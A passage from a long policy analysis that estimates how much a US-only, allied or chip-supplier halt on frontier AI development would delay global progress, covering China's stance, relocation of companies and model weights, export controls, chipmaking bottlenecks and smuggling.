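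Public statements from Beijing have been hostile to slowing down. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have also publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI, which suggests that they would resist any arrangement that kept China behind.

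Experts quoted by Qi in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, doubted that the American proposals were sincere. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said no company would slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, criticised American zero-sum thinking but said no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate.

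The Chinese government does worry about AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that an essay by the minister of state security, published the weekend before Guo spoke, listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. In his December post, Amodei called the chance that China would join a global pause "very low", though he thought the United States should try for one. He considered it more realistic that China would limit its own AI because of the threat to the Communist Party, while democracies slowed down and used security measures and export controls to hold China back.

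The AI Futures Project also thinks China might slow down if the United States does, because China wants AI development to be safe. The two countries could then have similar rules without a formal agreement, though they might sign one later. Leicht and Singer likewise leave open whether Chinese companies will use an American slowdown to gain ground or will face the same trade-offs over safety.

The September statements are poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to an actual halt. Chinese officials were reacting to an American executive who wanted slower AI development but also tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) says the ministry was answering the call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. If Washington stopped its own companies, Chinese commentators would find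 it harder to claim that Americans only wanted others to slow down.

The policies that slow China directly may therefore make it less willing to slow itself down. In the example, controls that halved Chinese compute would extend the 12-month catch-up time to at most about 17 months, while a Chinese decision to move at half speed would extend it to 24 months. If Beijing treated a halt with tighter controls as an attempt at containment, Washington would have to choose between the controls and a voluntary Chinese slowdown. If Beijing was going to race in any case, the controls would do no diplomatic harm. The AI Futures Project suggests that Washington could adjust its policy as it learned more, matching Chinese regulation with stricter rules of its own and relaxing them if China accelerated.

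## Relocation abroad and what the United Kingdom and European Union would add

The one-year estimate for a US-only halt assumes that Chinese developers would be the first to reach the point where American developers stopped. An American company, or a group of its researchers, might get past that point sooner by continuing abroad, because they would start from the frontier instead of several months behind it. They would need money, chips, model weights and people. The US government could probably keep most of the money and chips in the country, but weights are much easier to move, and most researchers could leave.

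### Moving a company and its chips

The US president could block an AI company's departure without asking Congress, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Taking chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them, so existing export rules apply. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions with foreign parties in response to an unusual threat from abroad. Almost any relocation requires such transactions, and the government has already used the law to restrict American investment in chips abroad. Banks, cloud companies and shippers that helped a company leave would risk prosecution too.

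A frontier company could hardly move abroad in secret. Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would have to move millions. If the company left its American chips behind, it would need new ones, and the US government could press chip makers not to supply them by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software.

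Redwood Research also argues that a company that moved abroad without its chips and code would fall behind its American competitors. That argument is weaker during a halt, when those competitors have stopped too. The company would only have to stay ahead of Chinese developers.

Some readers on the forum LessWrong found *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* too confident. One pointed out that the US government had not kept Nvidia's chips out of China. Another argued that the location of today's chips won't matter in two years, because what counts by then is where companies install new ones. The second objection is more serious, because if total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, today's chips will be a sixteenth of the total in two years.

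Some of the new chips are going to the Persian Gulf. The first phase of a joint UAE-US campus in Abu Dhabi, two buildings with 200 megawatts of power, was complete by early December 2026 (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). That is enough power for about 140,000 H100s. The Emirati company G42 plans a one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, within the five-gigawatt campus (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). Gulf funds also have money to invest. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that they were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

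The US government can influence these sites because it licenses the chips and American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024 (Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*). Under a halt, the government could order these companies not to train new frontier models in any data centre they control, at home or abroad. The order would have to be that broad because the November export rule exempts customers headquartered in the United States.

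The Trump administration already dislikes AI companies building abroad. On 20 November, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres in other countries, though he did not explain how it would work and had not yet told his own officials (Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He singled out a planned data centre in Finland (Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). His stated aim was to keep the data centres from China, not to enforce a halt. Still, a president who objects to a Finnish data centre in ordinary times would probably not let a whole AI company move abroad during a halt.

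### Copying model weights

A model's weights are a file that can be sent abroad over the internet. At one byte per weight, a model as large as Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send anywhere in under 40 minutes. Border controls can't catch such a transfer, so preventing it depends mostly on the company's own security and the threat of prison.

The law on exporting weights is unsettled. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. The rule banned exports of the most powerful models' weights to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. In most other places, only companies based in the United States or a close ally could store them, and only in data centres with strict security (Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). American developers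 could still have moved weights to Britain and most of western Europe, which counted as close allies. The rule also exempted weights that a developer publishes (CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*). If a halt had the same exemption, a developer could still give the best American model to everyone, including Chinese developers, by publishing its weights.

The Commerce Department can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Its export-control chief later told Congress that the order had not needed review by other agencies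 (S&P Global, 2026).

The order might not survive a court challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says Washington had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and had told industry three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. The legal doubts are greatest about remote use of a model, which is the part of the order that matters least for a halt. Sending the weights abroad is exporting in the ordinary sense.

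### Researchers who leave

Frontier companies depend heavily on people from other countries, many of whom could go home within weeks. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading companies were born abroad.

The United States has few ways to stop people from leaving. It can require a licence before a company shares controlled technology with foreign employees, as the June order did for Anthropic's staff. The Commerce Department exempted those employees from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Such a rule limits what new things employees can learn, but it can't remove what they already know, and it gives them a reason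 to leave.

Washington can also restrict work by "US persons", a category that includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar rule for frontier AI could cover an American in London or Paris, but not a French researcher who had gone home from California. It might also need new legislation, since Congress has authorised such limits only for particular kinds of work, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or for foreign military or intelligence services.

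In the LessWrong discussion of the Redwood Research analysis, its author conceded that American staff can probably move abroad, including to foreign AI companies. Mistral already employs many former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, and the US government has not objected. But the author expects the government to react more strongly to a mass departure, and doubts that staff could keep a lead without their code, money and chips.

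### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a rare case in which researchers measured how quickly a computing industry moved after a large country outlawed it. Miners run specialised computers that compete to earn new bitcoins by solving numerical puzzles. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research institute, tracks miners' total computing power and its location.

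Global Bitcoin mining power fell by 38 percent in June 2021, roughly China's share before its mining ban (Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*). It was lowest on 27 June, at 57 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second. About six months later, on 21 December, it had recovered to 194 exahashes, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

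| Share of global mining power | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 38% | About 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

China's reported share of Bitcoin mining rose from zero to 22 percent in one month, September 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks new mines could not have opened that fast. It suspects that many Chinese miners had never stopped and had hidden their location by routing traffic through other countries. Some of the growth elsewhere also came from new machines, so the figures overstate how much equipment crossed a border.

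AI training would be harder to move than cryptocurrency mining. A mining computer works alone and needs little besides electricity, so its owner can ship it anywhere with cheap power. Frontier training needs large, purpose-built sites. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and notes that many existing data centres would need extensive rebuilding to house such a campus's equipment. The miners were also free to take their machines abroad, whereas the US government could forbid the export of AI chips.

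Cheap electricity would attract AI developers less than it attracted miners. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper covering 85 countries, finds that the cost of producing AI compute varies by only 12 to 20 percent, because chips cost about the same everywhere. Stable rules, access to finance, good relations with customers and speed matter more. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, rank the United States and the UAE as the most attractive countries for data centres, largely because developers can get power there quickly. In their model for the Carnegie Endowment, a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt American site costs more than $500 million. Kazakhstan, the second most popular destination for miners, would be an unlikely home for a frontier developer.

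But an AI developer might not have to move any hardware. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia to get around American chip controls (Digital Watch's *AI development by Chinese companies shifts abroad*). A group that had the model weights and could rent enough chips might resume work within weeks, much sooner than the miners did. It would need a data-centre operator willing to defy Washington, which rules out the large American cloud companies and anyone who hopes to buy more Nvidia chips. Singapore showed little sign of defiance when it responded to the November export rule by asking for "trusted access" to chips (AFP's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after new U.S. curbs* (2026)).

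### The 2023 argument that a pause would push AI abroad

Opponents of a pause have warned about relocation since at least 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop for six months training models more powerful than GPT-4. These opponents argued that a pause in Western countries would drive development underground and into countries with looser rules. The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign companies, perhaps by working remotely. Illegal projects would rent computing power abroad, and other governments would invest in AI while they had a chance to get ahead.

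Spyware companies relocated when one country tightened its export controls, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. But spyware needs little more than programmers and code, while frontier AI also needs an enormous number of chips. Few countries have them, a constraint underweighted in the 2023 argument. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said there isn't really anywhere to go, because any country rich enough to host a frontier company is either a great power or depends on one. Another cited Crunchbase figures that put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. A single one-gigawatt campus would cost about 70 percent of Europe's total.

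It does take only one escape to undermine a halt. Leicht similarly argues that if a single major developer defects from a voluntary slowdown, almost as much risk remains (Leicht and Singer). A US-only halt could stop 95 percent of American frontier researchers and still fail to keep the frontier from advancing, if the other 5 percent took the model weights abroad and found enough chips.

### What the United Kingdom and European Union have

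Europe's own developers are a small part of the frontier. The United States and China accounted for nearly all the frontier training compute in a selection of notable models that Poleg charted in August 2026 from Epoch AI data. The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's AI compute (MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power*, 2026). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic.

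Google DeepMind is the exception, but a US-only halt would cover most of what it needs to continue. Its American parent company could not lawfully let it use Google's chips to get around the halt. The danger is that its researchers would resign and start again in the same city. They would not have to emigrate, and American limits on US persons would not apply to most of them. Only the British government could forbid them to train a more capable model in Britain.

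An allied halt would therefore add legal authority over people the US government can't reach, in the places where they would most like to live. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question whether countries other than the United States and China could compete at the frontier, for example by obtaining model weights from American developers. Britain and the EU's ability to compete depends much more on getting those weights than on the models they have now.

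### How much longer an allied halt would last

None of the published estimates for a US halt gives a separate figure for an allied one, but the earlier formulas can provide a rough range. They again assume that Chinese developers need 12 months to catch up and then move at 0.53 of the frontier's old speed. If the United States never restarts, a milestone that was 18 months away would arrive 28 months late.

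The calculation keeps the square-root relation between compute and research speed. It needs three more assumptions, and none of them is a measurement:

- The best independent European developer is 12 months behind and catches up at half the frontier's old speed.
- Researchers who leave an American company need six months to find money and chips.
- If they leave without weights, they start from open models that are six months behind, and also catch up at half speed.

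The table shows what would happen under a US-only halt if each of these developers worked in Europe, and what stopping them would add.

| Who continues in Europe | When they pass the halted level | Delay to the milestone, US-only halt | Gain from an allied halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent European developer | Month 24, after China | 28 months | None |
| Departing researchers without weights | Month 18, after China | 28 months | None |
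| Departing researchers with weights and a tenth of a leading American company's compute | Month 6 | 28 months | 6 months of catch-up time, no change to the milestone |
| Departing researchers with weights and half of that company's compute | Month 6 | 13.5 months | 6 months of catch-up time, 14.5 months to the milestone |

With a tenth of the compute, the departing researchers pass the halted level first but move so slowly that China still reaches the milestone before them. They would matter mainly if the United States planned to restart as soon as anyone passed the halted level, because the halt would then end after six months instead of 12.

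A leading company would find it hard to get half of its compute in Europe. If China's leading developer has a fifth of the country's 2.8 million H100 equivalents and the leading American developer has 3.5 times as much, the American company has about 2 million. A tenth of that is 200,000, somewhat more than the 140,000 H100s that the finished Abu Dhabi buildings could power. Half is 1 million, which would need 1.4 gigawatts if the chips were all H100s, and less if they were newer.

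An allied halt would therefore realistically add zero to six months of catch-up time, with the lower end more likely. If there is a one-in-ten chance that researchers relocate to Europe with both weights and chips, closing off that route adds less than three weeks on average. If the chance is even, it adds three months. Nearly all of this delay comes from preventing relocation. Stopping Mistral or another European developer adds nothing in these examples because China catches up first. A developer 12 months behind would have to advance at the frontier's full pre-halt speed to match China.

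Closing the United Kingdom and European Union to relocating AI developers would add less delay if other countries stayed open to them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced large projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031. If researchers turned away by Britain could start work in Abu Dhabi three months later than they would have in London, closing London to them would add at most three months to the delay.

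An allied halt would also stop Chinese companies from training frontier models in European data centres, but this would add little to the delay. If they could rent a fifth of the EU's compute, their total compute would grow by about 7 percent and their research speed by 3 percent, which would shorten the 12-month catch-up time by less than two weeks. The American rule on remote access is already meant to prevent such rentals.

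European developers would matter much more if China slowed down. Suppose a European developer bought a tenth of the 3.5 million H100 equivalents that an American halt might free each year. After two years it would have 700,000, about a third of the leading American company's compute, and could work at about 60% of the frontier's speed before the halt. If China kept its present policies, it would still reach the milestone about eight months before the European developer. But if China slowed to half speed, the European developer would get there first and cut the delay from 74 months to about 36, so stopping European developers would add about three years.

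## Estimates for a halt backed by the countries that supply AI chips

The countries that supply advanced AI chips could combine a halt with an embargo on new chips and on the machines and parts for making them. If China didn't join and the coalition never lifted its halt, a rough calculation gives a delay of two to eight years for milestones that were one and a half to three years away. The published estimates of more than a decade assume that China joins and that inspectors control existing chips.

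### Who controls each step of chipmaking

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's AI chips and make most chip-design software. China's leading designer is Huawei. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei is also trying to replace American design software. CSIS considers this harder than replacing Google's Android, because Huawei could build its phone system on open-source code but has to write design tools almost from scratch. Weak chips are less of a constraint than a shortage of chips, though, because a developer can use several weak ones in place of a strong one if it can get enough of them.

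Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), ASML also has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the next best kind. Export controls have kept every EUV machine out of China. But China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and it can still buy one immersion model.

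Chinese companies are far behind in making their own DUV machines. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that they are aiming for about five a year, while ASML makes 130. At five a year, they would need 36 years to build as many as China imported in those four years.

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. Chipmakers name each process generation in nanometres, and a smaller number means more computing power in the same space. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips. China's SMIC is still at 7 nanometres, which it reaches by printing each fine layer in several passes on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan supplies light-sensitive coatings for the wafers and many of the machines that apply them. Chinese toolmakers are more competitive in other equipment, such as etching and thin-film deposition machines.

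High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. China's CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, an advanced type, by the end of 2026 even though as few as 20 percent of its chips were usable, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gives the usable share as 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent for SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT has to make roughly two to three and a half times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones.

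The last step, packaging, joins the processor and its memory on a common base. TSMC leads here too, but packaging is probably the easiest step for China, which has some of the world's largest packaging companies. Those companies still need processors and memory, so the scarcest part limits how many AI chips China can finish. At the end of 2026, that part may well be memory.

### What an embargo would and would not stop

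An embargo would stop legal sales of new chips, memory and chipmaking machines. It could also gradually reduce what Chinese factories produce, because their imported machines need spare parts and maintenance. James reports that the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban the servicing of ASML machines that China already owns. The think tank ORF Middle East points out that the United States has to work through the Dutch government to regulate ASML. A coalition could therefore enforce such a ban much better than the United States could alone.

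China would keep its existing chips, which ChinaTalk put at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, and could still make some of its own. Its researchers would also keep finding better methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 243, and China's 2.8 million H100 equivalents could do what would take about 680 million with today's methods.

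The gain would probably be smaller under an embargo, because developers achieved the threefold rate while their compute was growing quickly, which let them test more ideas every year. If Chinese research ran at 0.53 times the frontier's old speed, as the compute gap between leading companies suggests, the yearly gain would be about 1.8-fold (3^0.53). Over five years, that would compound to an 18-fold improvement instead of a 243-fold one.

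Some methods also help only in large training runs. One participant in an online discussion of chip controls guessed that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, in which case a country with a fixed stock of chips would soon run short of improvements it could use. Another argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a far more efficient learning algorithm. Modest hardware would then be enough for superhuman AI, and an embargo would achieve very little. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this, because the developers who made the most progress also had the most chips.

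### When China might make advanced chips without foreign machines

In June 2026, Low and colleagues forecast that Chinese factories would use domestic immersion DUV machines for large-scale 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s, and domestic EUV machines for more advanced chips in the late 2030s. They used ASML's history as a guide. ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines in 2006, but commercial production using EUV began only in 2019.

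China completed an EUV prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it in a Shenzhen laboratory by reverse-engineering the company's machines, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’*. ASML took 13 years to go from a prototype to commercial production, and the same pace would take China to 2038. In August 2026, James described the machine as a prototype that had produced no chips. The following month, an analyst said China's EUV technology was at a similar stage to ASML's in 2004 (Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*), which at ASML's pace would put commercial production in 2041.

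China could be faster than ASML was, because it knows that the technology works, it has hired people who built it, and the state is paying. If it needed half as long as ASML, these two starting points would lead to about 2031 and 2034. Low and colleagues also cite other forecasts. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. Low and colleagues object that "pre-commercial" is vague, since ASML's own machines could be described that way for 13 years. CSIS passed on reports that Huawei aimed for 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2026 and volume production in 2027, but a prototype that had made no chips by August 2026 is far short of those targets.

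China looks closer to having its own DUV machines. In July 2026, a month after Low and colleagues' forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started manufacturing them. The first were due at the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong before the end of the year, and ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

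This makes the mid-2030s look rather late for DUV, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which is about large-scale commercial use. Slashdot reports that the machines perform worse than ASML's, that chipmakers could need many months to qualify them, and that some critical parts still come from Japan. A coalition that included Japan could withhold those parts.

For EUV, 2030 would be surprisingly early, and 2036 would be a little earlier than Low and colleagues expect. CSIS expects China to conceal major breakthroughs and thinks the United States might discover them one to two years late.

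### A range for a coalition without China

The efficiency gain and these two dates are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose that the halt and the embargo begin in January 2027, and that Chinese developers again need 12 months to reach the level where American developers stopped. Without a halt, the frontier's compute would have grown fourfold a year, as in Gan's model, and its efficiency threefold. Together these make a 12-fold yearly increase in effective compute, which means compute adjusted for better methods. If the frontier was *M* years from a milestone, then after catching up China needs

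years to the milestone = *M* × ln 12 / ln(*g* × *c*)

where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency and *c* the yearly growth of China's compute. The calculation uses 1.8 and 3 for *g*. It sets *c* at 1.15 under the embargo, because even the highest estimate from the Institute for Progress for Huawei's 2026 output would add only about 14 percent to China's stock. Once EUV production starts, or if there is no embargo, *c* is 2. That value is an assumption, and a new EUV factory would take time to reach it.

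For a milestone 18 months away when the halt begins, with *g* at 1.8 and no Chinese EUV, China reaches it about 5.2 years after catching up. The milestone therefore arrives 6.2 years after the halt begins instead of 1.5, a delay of 4.7 years. In the table, the low end of each range assumes a threefold efficiency gain and the high end a 1.8-fold gain.

| China's chip supply | Delay to a milestone 18 months away | Delay to a milestone 36 months away |
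|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 1.6 to 2.4 years | 2.2 to 3.8 years |
| Embargo, Chinese EUV production from 2030 | 2.2 to 3.3 years | 2.8 to 4.7 years |
| Embargo, Chinese EUV production from 2036 | 2.5 to 4.7 years | 4.0 to 7.3 years |
| Embargo, no Chinese EUV production | 2.5 to 4.7 years | 4.0 to 8.3 years |

The embargo adds between seven months and four and a half years to the delay a halt would cause without it. The date of Chinese EUV production matters most for distant milestones. If the milestone was only 18 months away, EUV production in 2036 makes no difference, because China reaches the milestone by early 2033 with chips it can make without EUV. If it was 36 months away, moving EUV production from 2036 to 2030 shortens the delay by up to two and a half years.

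These figures could easily be too high. Domestic DUV machines and better memory might let China's compute grow by 50 percent a year without EUV, which would cut the longest delay from 8.3 years to about 5.5. AI that does research could also make chips less important. If it raised the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to tenfold for everyone, the 2.5-year delay would fall to 1.8 years. The figures could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that China's methods keep improving at a constant rate for years while its stock of chips hardly grows, and it ignores chips that fail.

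The whole range also depends on the coalition continuing its halt after China has passed it. If the United States restarted as soon as China caught up, the embargo would add little delay, because Chinese developers would do most of the catching up with chips they already have. To delay global progress by several years, the coalition would have to accept Chinese leadership in AI for most of that period, even though the coalition would still own most of the world's chips.

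### Why the longest estimates need China's participation

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, the two governments take joint control of all new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The project calculated that if China hid the remaining 1.5 percent, it would need "somewhere north of a decade" to train a dangerous AI in secret.

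In the version of the scenario where China does this, the secret project reaches superintelligence in about 2044. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, the year superintelligence would have arrived without an agreement. The secret project therefore takes about 14 years to make progress that would normally take at most a year. A co-author explained that the project has only about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of those for AI research. At that ratio of 200 to 1, the square-root relation gives a similar result, with the secret project about 14 times slower.

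This calculation is of little use for estimating the effect of a coalition without China. The hidden 500,000 would be 1.5 percent of about 33 million, presumably China's own stock in the scenario. If China stayed outside the agreement, it could openly use all 33 million. Its research would then be about eight times as fast as the secret project's, and the same work would take less than two years instead of 14.

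The scenario slows improvements in software but doesn't embargo the world's chips. The supply of compute keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* by Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought worries that so many chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement collapsed.

A staff member at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, proposed a different version that would restrict the chips themselves, after working on the scenario for months. Governments would keep much of the agreement, but instead of building many data centres they would tightly limit the supply of compute and let algorithmic progress continue more slowly. The staff member thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years "in many world[s]", but gave the estimate in a forum comment without a calculation.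 One reply ranked the plan among about five that could compete with the one in *AI 2040*.

Suppose the world stopped adding chips and the milestone was 18 months away. By the same calculation as before, AI methods could improve by no more than about 25 percent a year for a 15-year delay, or 13 percent for a 30-year delay, compared with 200 percent for a threefold gain. By the square-root relation, AI research worldwide would then have to use only 1 to 4 percent of the compute it uses now. A ban on selling new chips couldn't achieve this, because existing chips would keep running. Governments would have to switch off most of those chips or control how they are used, in China as well as in the coalition.

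Scher and colleagues propose controls of this kind, to last for decades if necessary. Their agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 used, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents in one place outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict AI research, since better algorithms would otherwise produce dangerous models below the limit. They think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before the next country caught up. A chip embargo could extend that delay considerably if that country relied on imports.

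### Stockpiles and smuggling

China would probably see an embargo coming, because several governments would have to negotiate it and pass laws. It could use the time to import as many chips, memory stacks and machines as possible. It has also used disguised orders to get around export controls. Blablová and Rahman report an estimate that TSMC shipped more than two million processors for Huawei's Ascend 910B to shell companies after the controls had banned such sales. If China doubled its stock before an embargo began, its research would be about 40 percent faster, and the longest delay in the table would fall from 8.3 years to less than six.

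Smuggling would continue too. Between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the total Epoch AI thinks China had at the time. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of what went undetected. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that studies illicit networks, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought.

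Smuggling even a small number of chips into China would weaken an embargo, since China makes so few AI chips itself. But a coalition could do more against smuggling than the United States can alone. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could track every chip from the factory to its buyer. The coalition could also produce fewer chips during a halt, which would leave fewer to smuggle.

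### Pressure on Taiwan and rare earths

An embargo would give China another reason to threaten Taiwan, but blockading the island would cost China a great deal. A 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, cited in World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, warned that losing Taiwan's chips could reduce US economic output by 11 percent and China's by 16 percent. An embargo on AI chips alone would let China keep importing ordinary chips, so China would still have much to lose from a blockade.

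A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be unlikely to give Chinese developers many new AI chips. Fighting could damage TSMC's factories, which also depend on machines, parts and engineers from the rest of the coalition. Losing those factories could prolong the delay, since nobody could quickly replace them. The greater danger to an embargo is that China might frighten Taiwan, or the countries that would have to defend it, into dropping out.

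China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. It refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would review applications involving advanced chips case by case. A month later it suspended the rules for a year as part of a trade truce, and in return Washington suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

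Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that policymakers focus too narrowly on chips, cloud computing and models, while China strengthens its position in the inputs they depend on. During a halt the coalition would need fewer new AI chips, so a shortage of rare earths would do less harm to AI than to carmakers, arms manufacturers and makers of chip equipment. Those industries are large employers in Japan, South Korea and the United States, and to protect them, governments there might give up an embargo well before China had its own EUV machines.

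## The smallest coalition that would be enough

A longer delay would need a larger coalition. The United States alone could plausibly delay global AI progress by about a year. A five-year delay would probably require both the United States and China, with some control over who else buys AI chips. For a decade or more, those two would also need the chip suppliers and a way to stop any other country that continued development.

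### One year, five years or a decade

The United States alone would be nearly enough to delay global AI progress by one year. The AI Futures Project estimates that an American halt would cause a delay of about that length, and adding Britain and the European Union would mainly prevent researchers from continuing their work there. But in the earlier example where China pools its chips and races, it catches up in eight months, so a government that had to be sure of a 12-month delay would also want tighter chip controls.

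The chip-supply coalition could achieve a five-year delay without China only if the milestone is about three years away, Chinese methods improve slowly, and the United States keeps its halt in place long after China has overtaken it. An American president would find that last condition very hard to defend. Persuading China to join may be more practical, even though Beijing has shown little interest.

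If the United States and China both stopped, the delay would depend on the next developer in line. The European developer in the earlier example would catch up after two years. With a tenth of a leading American company's compute, it would then be a little over five years late in reaching a milestone that had been 18 months away. With a third of that compute, which it might get by buying chips that Americans no longer wanted, the delay would be three years. To prevent this, the two governments would have to keep spare chips off the market.

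A decade-long delay requires control over research too, because better methods help everyone. If methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then after ten years the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could do what takes about 945,000 H100s today. Developers who are catching up may improve even faster, as MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) suggests in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

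Scher and colleagues think their proposed restrictions on AI research are feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They decided against having governments dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, so that people could keep using today's AI. If governments did dismantle both, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

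### Removing one country at a time

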